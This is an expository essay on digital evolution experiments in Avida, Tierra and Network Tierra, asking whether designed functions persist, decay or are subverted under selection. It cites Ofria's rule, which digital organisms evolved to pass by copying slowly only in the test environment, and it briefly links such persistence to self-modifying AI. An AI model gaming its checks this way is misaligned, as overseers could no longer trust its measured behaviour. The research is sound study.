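# What digital evolution experiments show about designed goals persisting under selection

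## Digital organisms and what counts as a designed goal in one

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself with errors and competes with other programs for processor time or memory. Biologists and computer scientists have kept populations of such programs since about 1990, mostly to study evolution faster and in finer detail than living things allow. In *Avida*, a guide to one of the main software platforms, Ofria and Wilke give a speed of 20,000 generations a day for a population of 10,000 on a desktop computer. A similar experiment with bacteria took over a decade. Researchers can also read every instruction in every program and trace the exact ancestry of any survivor.

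In many of these experiments, a person writes the first program (the ancestor) by hand, decides which behaviour to reward, or sets a rule for the whole population. The designed goal is what the experimenter meant the organisms to do, and the designed function is the observable behaviour that carries it out. The programs then undergo mutation and selection for thousands of generations, and the experimenter uses records of the run to check whether the design lasted. Whether a design lasts is now also a question for AI systems that change their own code or are repeatedly retrained.

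A digital organism has functions but no represented aims. Nothing in its few dozen instructions describes a state to be reached, compares the present state with it and picks the next step accordingly. The goal exists in the experimenter's head and, at most, in a configuration file. People in the field often talk as if the organisms did have aims. The magazine Discover (2005) reported that some had "tricked" the computer scientist Charles Ofria, when in fact they had evolved code that ran on some inputs and stopped on others. All of these experiments therefore measure whether behaviour survives. They cannot show whether an intention would survive, because the program never had one.

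### One copy cycle in Avida

The digital organisms in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) descend from an ancestor that is a list of 50 instructions, drawn from a language of 26. Only 15 of the 50 have a function. The other 35 are copies of a single do-nothing instruction, which leave room for new functions to evolve.

The organism has its own simulated processor, which executes the list from the top. The first instruction sets aside empty memory for the offspring after the end of the program. The second searches for a two-instruction marker at the program's end, and the third moves the "write head", which points to where new code will go, to just past that marker. The processor then steps through the 35 fillers, and the next instruction marks the start of the copy loop.

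Inside the loop, an instruction named h-copy copies one of the parent's instructions into the new memory and moves both pointers forward one place. The processor then checks whether it has just copied the end marker. If it hasn't, it jumps back and copies the next instruction. If it has, it runs h-divide, which splits off the new code as a separate organism and returns the parent to its state at birth. The whole cycle takes 189 steps, with 39 to reach the loop and three for each of the 50 instructions. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) print the ancestor's code letter by letter in *Supplementary Information*, so this count can be checked.

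Mutations happen during copying. In this experiment, h-copy wrote a wrong instruction with probability 0.0025 each time it ran, and each finished copy also had a 5% chance of losing an instruction and a 5% chance of gaining one. A 50-instruction program therefore averaged 50 × 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.225 mutations per offspring, so roughly four copies in five were exact. Every mutant runs because the language has no illegal programs, but it may no longer do anything useful, such as reproduce.

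Avida's world in this experiment was a grid of 3,600 cells with one organism in each. The software put each newborn at random into its parent's cell or one of the eight around it, erasing any organism already there. Organisms died in no other way. Ofria and Wilke note that under random replacement about half of all organisms disappear before producing any offspring, so a program that copies itself faster than its neighbours has a large advantage.

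The experimenter sets the rules for allocating processor time. Every organism gets a basic allowance proportional to the length of its program, so a long program is not penalised merely for having more to copy. An organism can multiply that allowance by performing logic tasks. It reads 32-digit binary strings, combines them and outputs a result. If all 32 digits are correct for one of nine rewarded functions, the organism runs faster. The language's only logic operation is NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. An organism has to build every other logic function from NAND, and the reward rises with the number of NANDs a function needs.

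| Functions | Fewest NANDs needed | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

EQU, short for "equals", compares two numbers digit by digit and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The shortest program the researchers could write for it by hand took 19 instructions. The multipliers compound, so an organism that performs all nine functions runs 2²⁵ (about 33 million) times as fast as one of equal length that performs none. An organism is rewarded for each function only once in its lifetime, and the new speed takes effect only when it divides, for both parent and offspring. Ofria and Wilke attribute this delay to the risk that, if rewards came at once, mutants that performed tasks but never divided could take up all the processor time and stop reproduction.

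The ancestor could do none of the nine. After about 16,000 ancestral generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU.

### Tierra, Avida and Aevol

Steen Rasmussen made the first attempt at such a system, Core World, in 1990. Its programs shared one memory, and the copy command sometimes made mistakes. The programs soon wrote over one another until no working self-copier remained.

Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built the following year, solved this by making each program claim a block of memory before writing to it. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes putting an 80-instruction ancestor into a "soup" of about 60,000 bytes, where processor time stands in for energy and memory for space. When the soup fills up, the system removes the oldest programs. The programs have no tasks to perform, and *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna,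 Zaman and colleagues, 2013) identifies fast self-copying as the only thing selection favoured. Programs can run one another's code, and parasites evolved that depended on doing so.

Christoph Adami, Ofria and C. Titus Brown wrote Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, and Fortuna and colleagues call it the most widely used system for studying digital evolution. Adami had first worked with Tierra, where he gave extra processor cycles to programs that output the sum of two numbers. In *Digital Evolution*, an interview by O'Neill (2003), he named rewards for computation as the most important difference between the two systems. Most Avida experiments also prevent organisms from reading or writing each other's code, which rules out parasites like Tierra's.

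Beslon, who develops Aevol, designed it to study how the genomes of microorganisms evolve. An Aevol genome is a string of simulated DNA that encodes a set of traits. The simulator copies the genome, so Aevol's organisms are self-copying programs only in a loose sense. The experimenter fixes a target in advance. In the version presented in *A 4-base model for the Aevol in-silico experimental evolution platform*, fitness is w = exp(−½ Σ(zᵢ − Zᵢ)²), where zᵢ is the organism's value for trait i and Zᵢ is the target value. A perfect match scores 1, and an organism that is one unit off in a single trait scores about 0.61.

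### Selection with and without a stated target

Aevol's formula is a fitness function, an explicit score that an experimenter uses to decide which programs reproduce. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this kind of selection to horse breeding. To evolve a walking robot, for example, an experimenter might score each controller by how far the robot gets before it falls over, and breed from the best. The other kind the paper describes is natural selection, which has no target or score. Programs compete for memory and processor time, and those that leave more copies become more common.

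Tierra is an example of natural selection, a distinction Ray considered very important. Ray argued that if the simulator does the copying, its author must also decide in advance what selection will favour, and organisms cannot "invent their own fitness functions". Programs that copy themselves can succeed in ways their author never thought of.

Avida sits in between, because the experimenter picks the tasks and sets the size of each reward, much like a fitness function, but no one assigns an organism its number of offspring. As *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* explains, replication rates in Avida result from running the program in its environment. An organism's fitness is its reward multiplied by the efficiency of its copying, so a task that doubles processor time gives no advantage if it also doubles the number of steps the program needs to reproduce.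 In the EQU experiment, 13 of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU made copying less efficient, but the 32-fold reward more than made up for this. Lenski and colleagues calculated that 20 of the 23 would have been harmful if EQU had earned no reward.

Some biologists distrust these results because the experimenter designs so much of the digital world. Francisco Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, told O'Neill that computers "can give you only what you put in". That is a fair worry for anyone who wants to learn about bacteria. It matters much less here, because the question is whether a designed goal persists under selection, and it helps to know exactly what that goal was.

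### Three kinds of designed goal

Designed goals enter these experiments by three routes, and what holds each of them in place is different.

A designed goal can be a function written into the ancestor. In both Avida and Tierra, the ancestor copies itself with a loop that a person wrote. Nobody enforces this function once the run starts. It lasts if organisms that have it leave more descendants than those that lack it.

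EQU is the standard example of a task rewarded from outside. The ancestor could not perform it, and the experimenter made it a goal by listing it in a table of rewards. Selection favors such a task as long as the reward adds more to fitness than carrying out the task takes away.

*A rule imposed on the population.* Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand mutations without their also getting faster. According to Lehman and colleagues, he set Avida to pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment, and delete any mutant that was faster than its parent. The designed goal was a population whose copying speed never rose. Selection works against such a rule from the start, because any variant that passes the test but copies faster in the population will spread. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to climb.

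### Telling stability, decay and subversion apart

Stability means that a function is still performed after many generations in which it could have been lost. Persistence is weak evidence of stability if mutations rarely affect the function. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and knocking out any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. At a copying error rate of 0.0025 per instruction, about one offspring in twelve would have had an error in those 35. EQU still lasted to the end of the run because selection kept removing the defective mutants.

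A designed goal persists if the behaviour lasts, even if the code changes a good deal. Along the same line of descent, three separate steps each added another h-copy to the ancestor's loop, so that one pass eventually copied four instructions instead of one. Fitness rose by 36%, 15% and 8% at those steps. The designed function, self-copying, was stable throughout, although by the third step the loop was no longer as originally written.

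Decay is the loss of a function through mutation when selection no longer favours keeping it. Fewer and fewer organisms perform the function, and those that have lost it reproduce about as well as those that still have it. To check whether selection was protecting a function, an experimenter can disable the relevant code in an organism that performs it and run both versions in Avida's test environment, which measures a program's behaviour and copying speed away from the population. If the disabled version copies just as fast, selection was not protecting the function. This check is incomplete because the test environment leaves out interactions with other organisms and does not properly reproduce limited resources.

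Subversion is the spread of variants that gain from a measure, rule or function without delivering what its designer intended. These variants do better than the rest, while the official score stays high or even improves. Under Ofria's rule, the survivors had all passed the test, but copying in the population still sped up. Ofria could see this only because he also measured copying speed in the population itself. He could not have distinguished subversion from stability using the test results alone.

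An organism can use a strange method without subverting the designed goal. Avida checks only an organism's output, not how the organism produced it. Adami told Discover that some of the ways his organisms had evolved to add numbers "seemed completely insane", but they still produced correct sums, which was the designed goal.

Not every loss is due to decay. The step-by-step record that Lenski and colleagues published shows one lineage gaining the NOT function at its 34th mutational step and losing it at the 40th, although the reward for NOT had not changed. The mutation that destroyed NOT also produced AND, which earned twice the reward, so the lineage had a net gain. It regained NOT at the 61st step.

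## What evolution kept of Tierra's hand-written programs

In *The Tierran Ancestor* (1995), Ray explains that he wrote Tierra's 80-instruction ancestor to debug the simulator and designed it only to copy itself. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he wrote that he wanted organisms to go beyond his design and evolve structures "not designed-in or preconceived by the creator".

The ancestor first measures its length by finding the markers at its beginning and end and subtracting one address from the other. It then requests a block of memory of that length, calls a copy procedure that copies the program into the block one instruction at a time, and splits the block off as an independent offspring. The markers are short patterns made from two kinds of do-nothing instruction, written as 0 and 1. A jump or call comes with its own pattern, and the system searches for the nearest complementary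 one, so 0001 leads to 1110. These patterns take up 48 of the ancestor's 80 instructions.

### Why short programs won

The ancestor takes 839 processor steps to make its first copy. About 800 of them are in the copy loop, which takes ten steps to copy each instruction. In the runs where programs shrank, every program got about the same amount of processor time whatever its length, so a program half as long could reproduce about twice as often.

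In runs with identical settings, programs stopped shrinking at different lengths, including 30, 27 and 22 instructions. Ray (1996), in *compact code*, gives 22 as the apparent limit for a program that copies itself unaided. The 22-instruction program copied itself in 146 steps, almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Most of the gain came from being 3.6 times shorter, and the rest from using fewer steps per instruction copied. Programs also shrank when Ray (1995) used a different instruction set. An 82-instruction ancestor evolved into a 24-instruction program, and the time to make a copy fell from 688 steps to 95.

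The pressure to shrink came from how Tierra allocated processor time. When Ray made each program's share proportional to its length, programs stayed at 80-odd instructions for long periods, up to 1.44 billion executed instructions in one run. They then jumped to 400 to 800 instructions within one or two million executed instructions. When he favoured long programs, one run produced some with more than 23,000 instructions.

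Even with equal processor time, a longer program could take over if it reproduced faster. Thearling and Ray (1997), in *Evolving Parallel Computation*, let each program use several processors at once and started with an ancestor that used two. In nearly all of the more than sixty runs, programs first got shorter and then began adding processors. In the run they describe in detail, programs grew from 36 to 44 instructions as they went from two processors to four. The longer programs took over because they reproduced in about 30% less time.

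Evolution also rewrote the parts of the ancestor that it kept. One descendant copied three instructions on each pass through the loop, which reduced the steps needed per instruction from ten to six. In another run, programs lost the marker at their end and instead calculated their length by doubling the distance from their beginning to a marker in the middle. The computer scientist Lance Williams later dismissed what had evolved in programs of this sort as "degenerate methods of self-replication", meaning that evolution had simplified the copying method without producing a more complex one. But the programs still copied themselves, which is what matters for whether a design persists.

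### Parasites that ran their neighbours' code

A single flipped bit in the ancestor can produce a parasite one generation later. The ancestor marks its copy procedure with 1100 and the end of the program with 1110. If a mutation changes the third digit of the copy marker, that marker also reads 1110, so the search for the end stops there and the program calculates its length as 45. It then copies only its first 45 instructions, so the offspring has no copy procedure.

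This offspring cannot reproduce alone. In a crowded soup, however, its call for a copy procedure can locate the matching pattern in a neighbour within the search limit, usually 200 to 400 instructions. Tierra's programs can run one another's code, so the parasite's processor runs the neighbour's copy loop. The processor still holds the parasite's own location and length, so the loop copies the parasite. Ray's *parasites* (1996) reports that such programs replicated almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only about half as much to copy. The host loses nothing directly, and in Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), Ray compared a parasite to "a person reading a newspaper from over your shoulder".

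Parasites still depended on hosts. Ray (1995), in *Ecology*, turned mutation off and ran the 45-instruction parasite together with the ancestor. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could not reach a copy procedure. Their failed calls counted as errors, and Tierra removes programs sooner if they make many errors. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles. In another trial without mutation, Ray let 20 sizes of host compete for 30 million instructions, and only the eight smallest survived. When he added the parasite, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite. So parasites could preserve longer programs that would otherwise have died out.

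Some hosts evolved ways to exploit the parasites in turn. One of these hyper-parasites differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions. It measured itself again after every copy, which reset the location and length held in the processor. When a parasite's processor ran this code, it picked up the hyper-parasite's location and length and copied the hyper-parasite from then on. According to Ray (1996, *hyper-parasites*), this could quickly eliminate the parasites. Programs of 61 instructions then evolved that could reproduce only next to similar programs, because their jumps led into a neighbour's code. Cheats of 27 instructions appeared between them and captured the processors as they passed.

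The population kept the ability to copy through all of this, although individual programs could lose it. A parasite could lose the copy procedure only because its neighbours still had one. Ray also cut the ancestor by hand into pieces of 46 and 64 instructions. Neither piece could replicate alone, but both replicated when he put them together. Exact copying was less secure. At the most chaotic points in the long runs where processor time was proportional to program length, no program produced offspring even of its own length, though accurate copiers later took over again.

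Copying is a special case, however, because a population that loses it altogether dies out. A program can lose other functions and still reproduce, but the original ancestor had no functions other than copying.

### An ancestor with something to lose

The ancestor that Ray wrote in 1996 for a networked version of Tierra did have such a function. At ATR, a research institute near Kyoto, he wanted digital organisms to become more complex and thought a more varied environment might help. *Network Tierra* (Ray, 1998) describes about 150 computers in Japan, the United States and Europe, each running Tierra as an "island" that organisms could travel to. Tierra used only spare processor time and paused for ten minutes whenever someone touched the keyboard or mouse. At random intervals, an event Ray called the apocalypse killed every organism on a machine, so a lineage that never moved would eventually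 die out.

The network ancestor ran several processors on one program. Ray called each processor a cell, and a group of cells that executed the same code a tissue. As Ray explains in *The Network Ancestor* (1998), the program had 320 bytes of code divided into six "genes":

| Gene | What it did |
|---|---|
| sel | measured the program |
| dif | sent the first two cells to different parts of the code |
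| rep | ran reproduction |
| sen | ran sensing |
| cop | copied data, for both tissues |
| dev | multiplied cells, for both tissues |

Two reproductive cells each copied half the code, which took about 1,030 steps. Meanwhile, eight sensory cells each collected data about a different machine. They scored each machine by dividing its speed by the number of organisms on it, and compared the scores in pairs over three rounds. For example, a machine that ran 9,000 instructions a second for 90 organisms would score 100 and lose to one that ran 6,000 for 20 organisms, which would score 300. One pass of sensing took about 510 steps, so the organism had time for two. It carried the winner of the first pass into the second, so it compared 15 machines in all before sending its offspring to the best one.

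Where an organism sent its offspring could greatly affect how many survived. Ray (1998) monitored 148 machines for 48 hours and found that 37% of the speed readings were zero, meaning that Tierra was paused. Organisms sent to a paused machine died, so a parent that picked destinations at random would have lost more than a third of its offspring.

### How the sensing routine disappeared

From 1996 until the autumn of 1997, evolution kept removing the sensory system, usually within a day. Ray put the number of tests in the hundreds. The tests covered several versions of the ancestor, and the early versions had only one sensory cell.

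In a four-day run in November 1996, sensing disappeared in two stages. An organism that Ray sampled halfway through had stopped comparing machines. It stepped through the list of addresses and sent its offspring to whichever came next, so they went to more or less random places. One he sampled at the end had no sensory cell. In a December run on about 140 machines, the organisms again degenerated into stepping through the list, then lost the sensory cell. The survivors chose destinations with a random number generator.

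Sensing slowed reproduction in the November run because Ray had limited each organism to 16 cells. The number of reproductive cells was normally a power of two, so an organism with even one sensory cell could have only eight reproductive cells. An organism that lost its sensory cells could have 16 and copy itself in roughly half the time.

Ray (1998), in *Non-functional Sensory System*, analyzes a typical descendant of the ten-celled ancestor from the runs with faulty sensors. It had lost the dif and sen genes but kept the other four. It had 256 reproductive cells, the maximum Ray allowed in that run. Its code had grown from 320 bytes to 4,352, of which it executed only 125. Yet it finished copying in 202 steps, because each cell had just 17 bytes to copy. It then left its offspring on the same machine and migrated, as the apocalypse required, but it took its destination address from a random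 place in memory instead of choosing one.

Ray first blamed bugs that made the data about other machines unreliable, and his team fixed several of the bugs before the December run. When sensing disappeared again, he suggested that the ancestor compared too few machines, or that the machines' speeds changed too erratically to predict. He gave the next version eight sensory cells, but selection removed those too.

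Ray credits his colleague Joseph Hart with discovering more bugs in the simulator at the end of October 1997. Each organism was supposed to start reading the list of machines at a random position, but one bug reset that position to the top. Every organism therefore saw the same 15 or so machines, and on a network of 150 it could not sense about 90% of them. Sensing was probably worse than moving at random, because organisms that all chose from the same 15 machines would crowd them, while an organism that moved at random could also reach the other 135.

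### What changed once the sensors worked

On 3 November 1997, Ray's team started a run on a repaired network of 60 machines at ATR, and the sensory system survived for the first time. A second run began on 11 November. In *Functional Sensory System* (1998), Ray reports that the system "remained intact indefinitely", which can mean at most 16 weeks because the paper is dated 23 February 1998. He doesn't say how many runs used the repaired network or how long each one lasted.

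The surviving system changed a lot. The reproductive and sensory tissues each stayed between 4 and 32 cells, well below the 256-cell limit that organisms without sensors tended to reach. Several times, a gene was present in two copies, one used by each tissue, and the copies gradually diverged in structure and function.

The rules for choosing a machine changed too. Ray's hand-written program had one rule, to send its offspring to the machine with the most processor speed per organism. Its descendants used a wide variety of rules, both for placing offspring and for moving themselves. Ray and Hart (1999), in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, likewise report diverse methods of finding processor time.

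Whether the design lasted therefore depends on how precisely one describes it. The general function of gathering data about other machines and using it to choose a destination was stable, but at least some lineages lost Ray's particular rule while keeping the sensory system as a whole. Selection could keep sensing because it helped organisms reproduce, and any rule that helped at least as much as Ray's could replace it.

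*Evolution of Complexity* (Ray, 2000) reports that the sensory tissue later split into two groups of cells that divided its work, raising the number of cell types from two to three. This is weaker evidence than the survival of sensing, because Ray counted cells as different types if they executed different sets of instructions, and he acknowledged that such differences can be trivial. Telling whether a difference matters requires working out what the evolved machine code does, and Ray could automate only part of that analysis.

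### How far the comparison can be trusted

Ray concluded that the faulty sensors disappeared because they did not help organisms reproduce, and that the working ones lasted because they did. Without the repair, this argument would be circular, because the sensors' survival would be the only evidence that they helped. But the repair made sensing more useful while it still required code and processors, and the sensors then persisted instead of disappearing. This supports the idea that a designed function persists when its benefit to reproduction outweighs the resources it uses. Ray recognised that the accident had produced an interesting test.

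The comparison is still much weaker than a randomised experiment. Ray fixed several bugs together during development, so the result can't be attributed to any one fix. The networks also differed, since many of the failed tests ran across continents, where connections often lost data, while the first success came on 60 machines at one institute. This difference probably isn't the whole explanation, because the sensors kept disappearing after Ray went back to local networks in February 1997. The reports are also mainly descriptive. Ray calls *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, the 1998 paper that contains the comparison, a "progress report", and Ray and Hart call their account a "descriptive natural history".

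Ray was also trying to get this result. Survival of the two cell types was the project's first milestone, and he spent about a year and a half changing the ancestor and the network until both survived. In 1996, mutations damaged the code that checked how old the data was, and organisms began to request new data constantly, which increased network traffic from these requests by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Ray eventually took over this part of the sensing by having the simulator refresh the data automatically and removing the instruction for requesting it. Network Tierra is therefore good evidence that a person can build an environment in which a designed function lasts, but poor evidence about how often one would last in an environment that nobody had adjusted for the purpose.

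Ray would have learned more by turning mutation off and running organisms with sensors against otherwise identical ones without them on the repaired network. He had already run similar contests in the original Tierra, with a 79-instruction program against others of different lengths. An 80-instruction rival coexisted with it, while a 93-instruction one died out after about 6 million executed instructions. An 89-instruction program that needed about 40% more steps than normal to replicate died out in under a million. The same method could have measured how much sensing helped, and whether the evolved rules for choosing a machine were better than Ray's.

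## Why functions decay when they stop paying

Ray's sensory system lasted in Network Tierra only when it helped organisms reproduce. A little help may not be enough, because copying errors keep breaking the code behind every function. Offspring that lose a function but reproduce almost as fast as the rest build up and can eventually take over the population. A short calculation shows how large an advantage a function needs to survive.

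### How large the advantage has to be

Suppose that organisms with a function (carriers) leave 1 + s offspring for every one that a non-carrier leaves. Each offspring of a carrier loses the function with probability u, and no lineage regains it. If carriers make up a share p of the population, they produce p(1 + s) offspring and the non-carriers produce 1 − p, which makes 1 + sp in all. A fraction 1 − u of the carriers' offspring still have the function, so the carriers' new share is

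p′ = p(1 + s)(1 − u) / (1 + sp)

The share settles when p′ equals p, which happens when 1 + sp = (1 + s)(1 − u). Solving for p gives

p = 1 − u(1 + s)/s

This is above zero only if s is greater than u/(1 − u), which is close to u when u is small. The function has to raise reproduction by slightly more than the rate at which mutation destroys it.

The table shows what happens if every organism starts with the function and mutation destroys it in one copy out of a hundred (u = 0.01).

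| Effect of the function on reproduction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| +100% | 98% of organisms have it in the long run |
| +10% | 89% have it in the long run |
| +2% | 49% have it in the long run |
| +1% | Half have lost it after about 99 generations, and it eventually disappears |
| None | Half have lost it after about 69 generations, and it eventually disappears |
| −5% | Half have lost it after about 32 generations, and it eventually disappears |

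A function that raises reproduction by 1% still disappears, because the threshold is 1.01%. However large the reward, the carriers' share can't exceed 1 − u, because some offspring are always born without the function. Even with its 32-fold reward, EQU in the experiment by Lenski and colleagues would have a long-run share of about 91%, because about one offspring in twelve had an error in the code it depended on. The presence of some organisms without a function therefore doesn't show that it is decaying.

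The more instructions a function depends on, the larger the advantage it needs to persist. At the error rate in that experiment (0.0025 per instruction), a function that depends on five instructions needs an advantage of about 1.3%, while one that depends on 35 needs about 9%.

More accurate copying delays the loss of a useless function much more than the loss of one that reduces fitness. If u, the chance per generation of losing the function through a copying error, falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the time until half the population has lost a useless function rises from 69 generations to 693. For a function that reduces fitness by 5%, it rises only from 32 to 77, because once a few organisms have lost the function, they outbreed the rest.

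The formula also assumes a large population. In a very small population, chance can remove even a function that selection strongly favours, including self-copying. *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations* describes Avida runs of 250,000 generations in which 47 of 100 populations of ten organisms died out. The programs in those 47 populations had grown long and accumulated harmful mutations until none of their offspring could reproduce. One of 100 populations of twenty died out, and every population of thirty or more survived.

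### What generalists lost when only EQU paid

Under relaxed selection, a function that used to raise reproduction no longer does. Biologists have long disagreed about why such functions disappear, and cave animals are a standard example. Their eyes may have degenerated because mutations that damaged them did no harm in the dark, an explanation called mutation accumulation. Or losing their eyes may have brought some advantage, such as saving energy. Biologists call this antagonistic pleiotropy, because the same mutation helps in one respect and harms in another. In the formula, s is zero in the first case and negative in the second.

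These are hard to tell apart in cave fish, but Avida lets an experimenter test every mutation in a lineage. In *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms*, Ostrowski (2005) first evolved ten "generalists" in an environment that rewarded all nine logic functions. Each generalist could perform six to nine of the functions, including EQU. Ostrowski then started ten populations from each generalist and rewarded only EQU. Each of the 100 populations had 3,600 organisms, with an average of 0.1 mutations per copy.

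Organisms now received a reward every time they performed EQU, and most populations evolved to perform it tens or hundreds of times per life cycle. Fitness rose in all 100 populations. All of them evolved to perform fewer functions on average, but only seven lost every unrewarded function.

To find out why functions disappeared, Ostrowski traced the line of descent from each generalist to the most common organism at the end of the run and measured how each mutation along it affected fitness. Of the 470 mutational steps that caused a lasting loss of at least one function, 167 (36%) raised fitness and 303 (64%) were neutral or harmful. Avida's organisms don't normally exchange genes, so a harmful mutation can spread along with a helpful one in the same program.

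Most losses were therefore not improvements. But losing a function raised fitness more often than the other mutations on the same lines of descent, only 24% of which were beneficial. This was true for eight of the ten generalists, and the difference was statistically significant for seven. A loss could help by saving the processor steps that the useless function took, or by changing shared instructions in a way that improved EQU. Ostrowski counted both as antagonistic pleiotropy, so the figures don't show how often each occurred.

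Ostrowski also repeated the experiment at 0.01 and 0.3 mutations per copy. Functions usually decayed faster at higher mutation rates, as the formula predicts. To compare the causes of loss fairly, Ostrowski made the low-mutation runs ten times as long as the original runs and the high-mutation runs a third as long, so that each lineage accumulated a similar number of mutations.

| Mutations per copy | Losses per run that raised fitness | Losses per run that did not |
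|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.92 | 2.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 3.03 |
| 0.3 | 1.38 | 3.20 |

Total losses were between 4.6 and 4.7 at all three rates. A thirtyfold change in the mutation rate changed how long the losses took but hardly changed their number for a given supply of mutations. It also shifted the balance between the two causes, with beneficial losses making up 41% of the total at the lowest rate and 30% at the highest. Ostrowski suspects that at the highest rate, mutations in competing lineages, or harmful mutations in the same organism, interfered with beneficial ones.

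The survival of so many useless functions is harder to explain. The runs may have been too short for mutation to destroy them. Ostrowski tested this with the generalist whose descendants had lost the least. When EQU was rewarded, all ten of its populations had kept the unrewarded functions AND and OR. When Ostrowski repeated the runs with no reward for any function, all ten populations lost every function, including EQU. Mutation therefore had enough time to destroy AND and OR, so the reward for EQU must have protected them indirectly, because they depended on some of the same instructions as EQU.

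The length of the runs supports this. Later experiments of the same length with the same generalist averaged 2,845 generations (Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski, 2015, *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*). At 0.1 mutations per copy, a useless function that took up a fifth of the program would disappear from half the population in about 34 generations if every mutation in its code destroyed it. If only one in ten did, half the population would still lose it within 350 generations.

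### How small a reward can protect a function

Avida's standard rewards are enormous in biological terms, since even the smallest doubles an organism's processor time. A 2011 experiment tested much smaller ones. After populations had evolved under the standard rewards, the experimenters gave all nine functions the same small reward and let evolution continue for another 10,000 generations, with 20 repeats at each of eight reward sizes. Populations kept 7.65 functions on average when each function raised fitness by 25%, about half when the benefit was roughly 20%, and none when it was 7.5% or less.

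The experimenters concluded that selection in Avida does not act on benefits of 7.5% or less, and that random drift largely determines what happens to benefits below about 20%. They then argued much more broadly that mutations of small effect are a serious obstacle to progressive evolution by natural selection. They also warned that the build-up of slightly harmful mutations could damage human health.

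The numbers are plausible, but they depend largely on the experiment's settings. Programs averaged 0.85 mutations per copy, more than eight times as many as in Ostrowski's main experiment. Each copied instruction had a 0.75% chance of being wrong, so a function that depended on eleven instructions would disappear in about 8% of copies from these errors alone. According to the formula, it would need an advantage of about 9% to persist at all, and about 19% to stay in half the population. These figures are close to the experiment's results, and they would be much lower if copying were more accurate.

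Drift is a poor explanation for a threshold this high. The experimenters cite a standard rule that drift outweighs selection when a mutation changes fitness by less than 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size. For 3,600 organisms, that is about 0.014%. The effective size is often smaller than the number of organisms, but it would have to be about seven for drift to outweigh a 7.5% benefit.

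The word "invisible" is also too strong. The experimenters counted a function as successful only if at least half the organisms performed it at the end. By the formula, a function that depended on six instructions and raised fitness by 7.5% would remain in about 37% of the population. Selection would maintain it indefinitely, but the experimenters would count it as lost.

The formula is only a rough guide here because it assumes that lost functions never return. In 20 runs without rewards, mutation alone produced seven of the nine functions, all except EQU and XOR. The experimenters did not repeat the small-reward runs at a lower mutation rate, which would have been the most direct test of whether copying errors set the threshold. But when they lowered the rate to 0.5 under the standard rewards, the average share of organisms performing each successful function rose from 84.5% to 90%.

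The experiment shows that a designed function can decay while it is still rewarded, if the reward is too small for the error rate. It does not give a general limit on what selection can preserve. To apply its 7.5% or 20% figure to a living species, one would need to know how often mutation destroys the function in that species.

Winston Ewert, an intelligent-design advocate, also complained that Avida's developers had picked functions that would evolve easily. *Once again, desperately dissing Avida*, a Panda's Thumb blog post defending the research, replies that a test of whether complex functions can evolve from simpler useful ones has to reward the simpler ones. It points out that EQU never evolved in the 50 control runs that rewarded EQU alone. This is a good answer to Ewert, but it only justifies having the rewards. Anyone using Avida to estimate how quickly functions evolve or decay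 in nature still has to justify the size of the rewards and the mutation rate.

### Signals that depend on a receiver

In these experiments, the experimenter decides how much a function benefits an organism. The benefit of a signal depends instead on how other organisms respond to it, so a signal can stop being beneficial even if neither the signaller nor the experimenter's rewards change.

Weigel, Testa and colleagues (2015), in *Context matters*, studied this in a version of Avida with sexual reproduction. They added one instruction that broadcast a signal to nearby organisms and another that chose a mate from the senders of the last eight signals received. Both instructions took processor time. The receiver could favour the signaller with the highest "merit", which reflects how well an organism earns processor time.

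The populations had evolved in conditions where an organism had to receive a signal to mate. Weigel and colleagues kept this requirement in some runs and removed it in others, where an organism that received no signal mated with a random partner. They also varied the population size from about 340 to 7,140 and placed the two instructions either next to each other or as far apart as possible. They set the strength of the preference for the best signaller at 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or zero. At zero, organisms mated at random, whether or not their partner had signalled. They did 7,500 runs of about 700 generations each.

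Preference did more than any other factor to prevent the loss of signalling. When mating required a signal, populations lost signalling completely only if there was no preference. Population size made no significant difference in these runs, but the distance between the two instructions did. That distance did not matter when signalling was optional.

Weigel and colleagues conclude that even a modest preference is enough to maintain a signal. However, the lowest nonzero preference they tested was 25%, so the minimum could be anywhere between zero and 25%. The runs were probably long enough to reveal decay. At their copying error rate of 0.75% per instruction, a useless function that depended on a single instruction would remain in only about 0.5% of organisms after 700 generations. Some organisms had spare copies of the signalling instruction, which would slow the loss.

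### Losing EQU and evolving it again

A function that has decayed may come back if it is rewarded again. Yedid (2007), in *Exploring Mass Extinction and Recovery in Communities of Digital Organisms*, studied Avida communities in which organisms competed for limited resources and some could live on what others produced. Yedid subjected them to two kinds of mass extinction. A "pulse" instantly killed most organisms at random. A "press" sharply reduced the supply of resources for a period, during which functions that depended on those resources brought less reward.

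Communities recovered much more slowly from a press than from a pulse because of which organisms survived, not how many died. The long period of scarcity in a press had selected for organisms suited to scarcity, and these were a poor starting point for rebuilding the community. Recovery from a pulse was also slow when Yedid chose survivors that resembled those of a press instead of leaving survival to chance.

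Yedid then followed EQU through the 100 press extinctions. Whether EQU evolved afterwards depended on whether it had evolved before. But it often reappeared in lineages that had never had it, not only in descendants of the organisms that had lost it.

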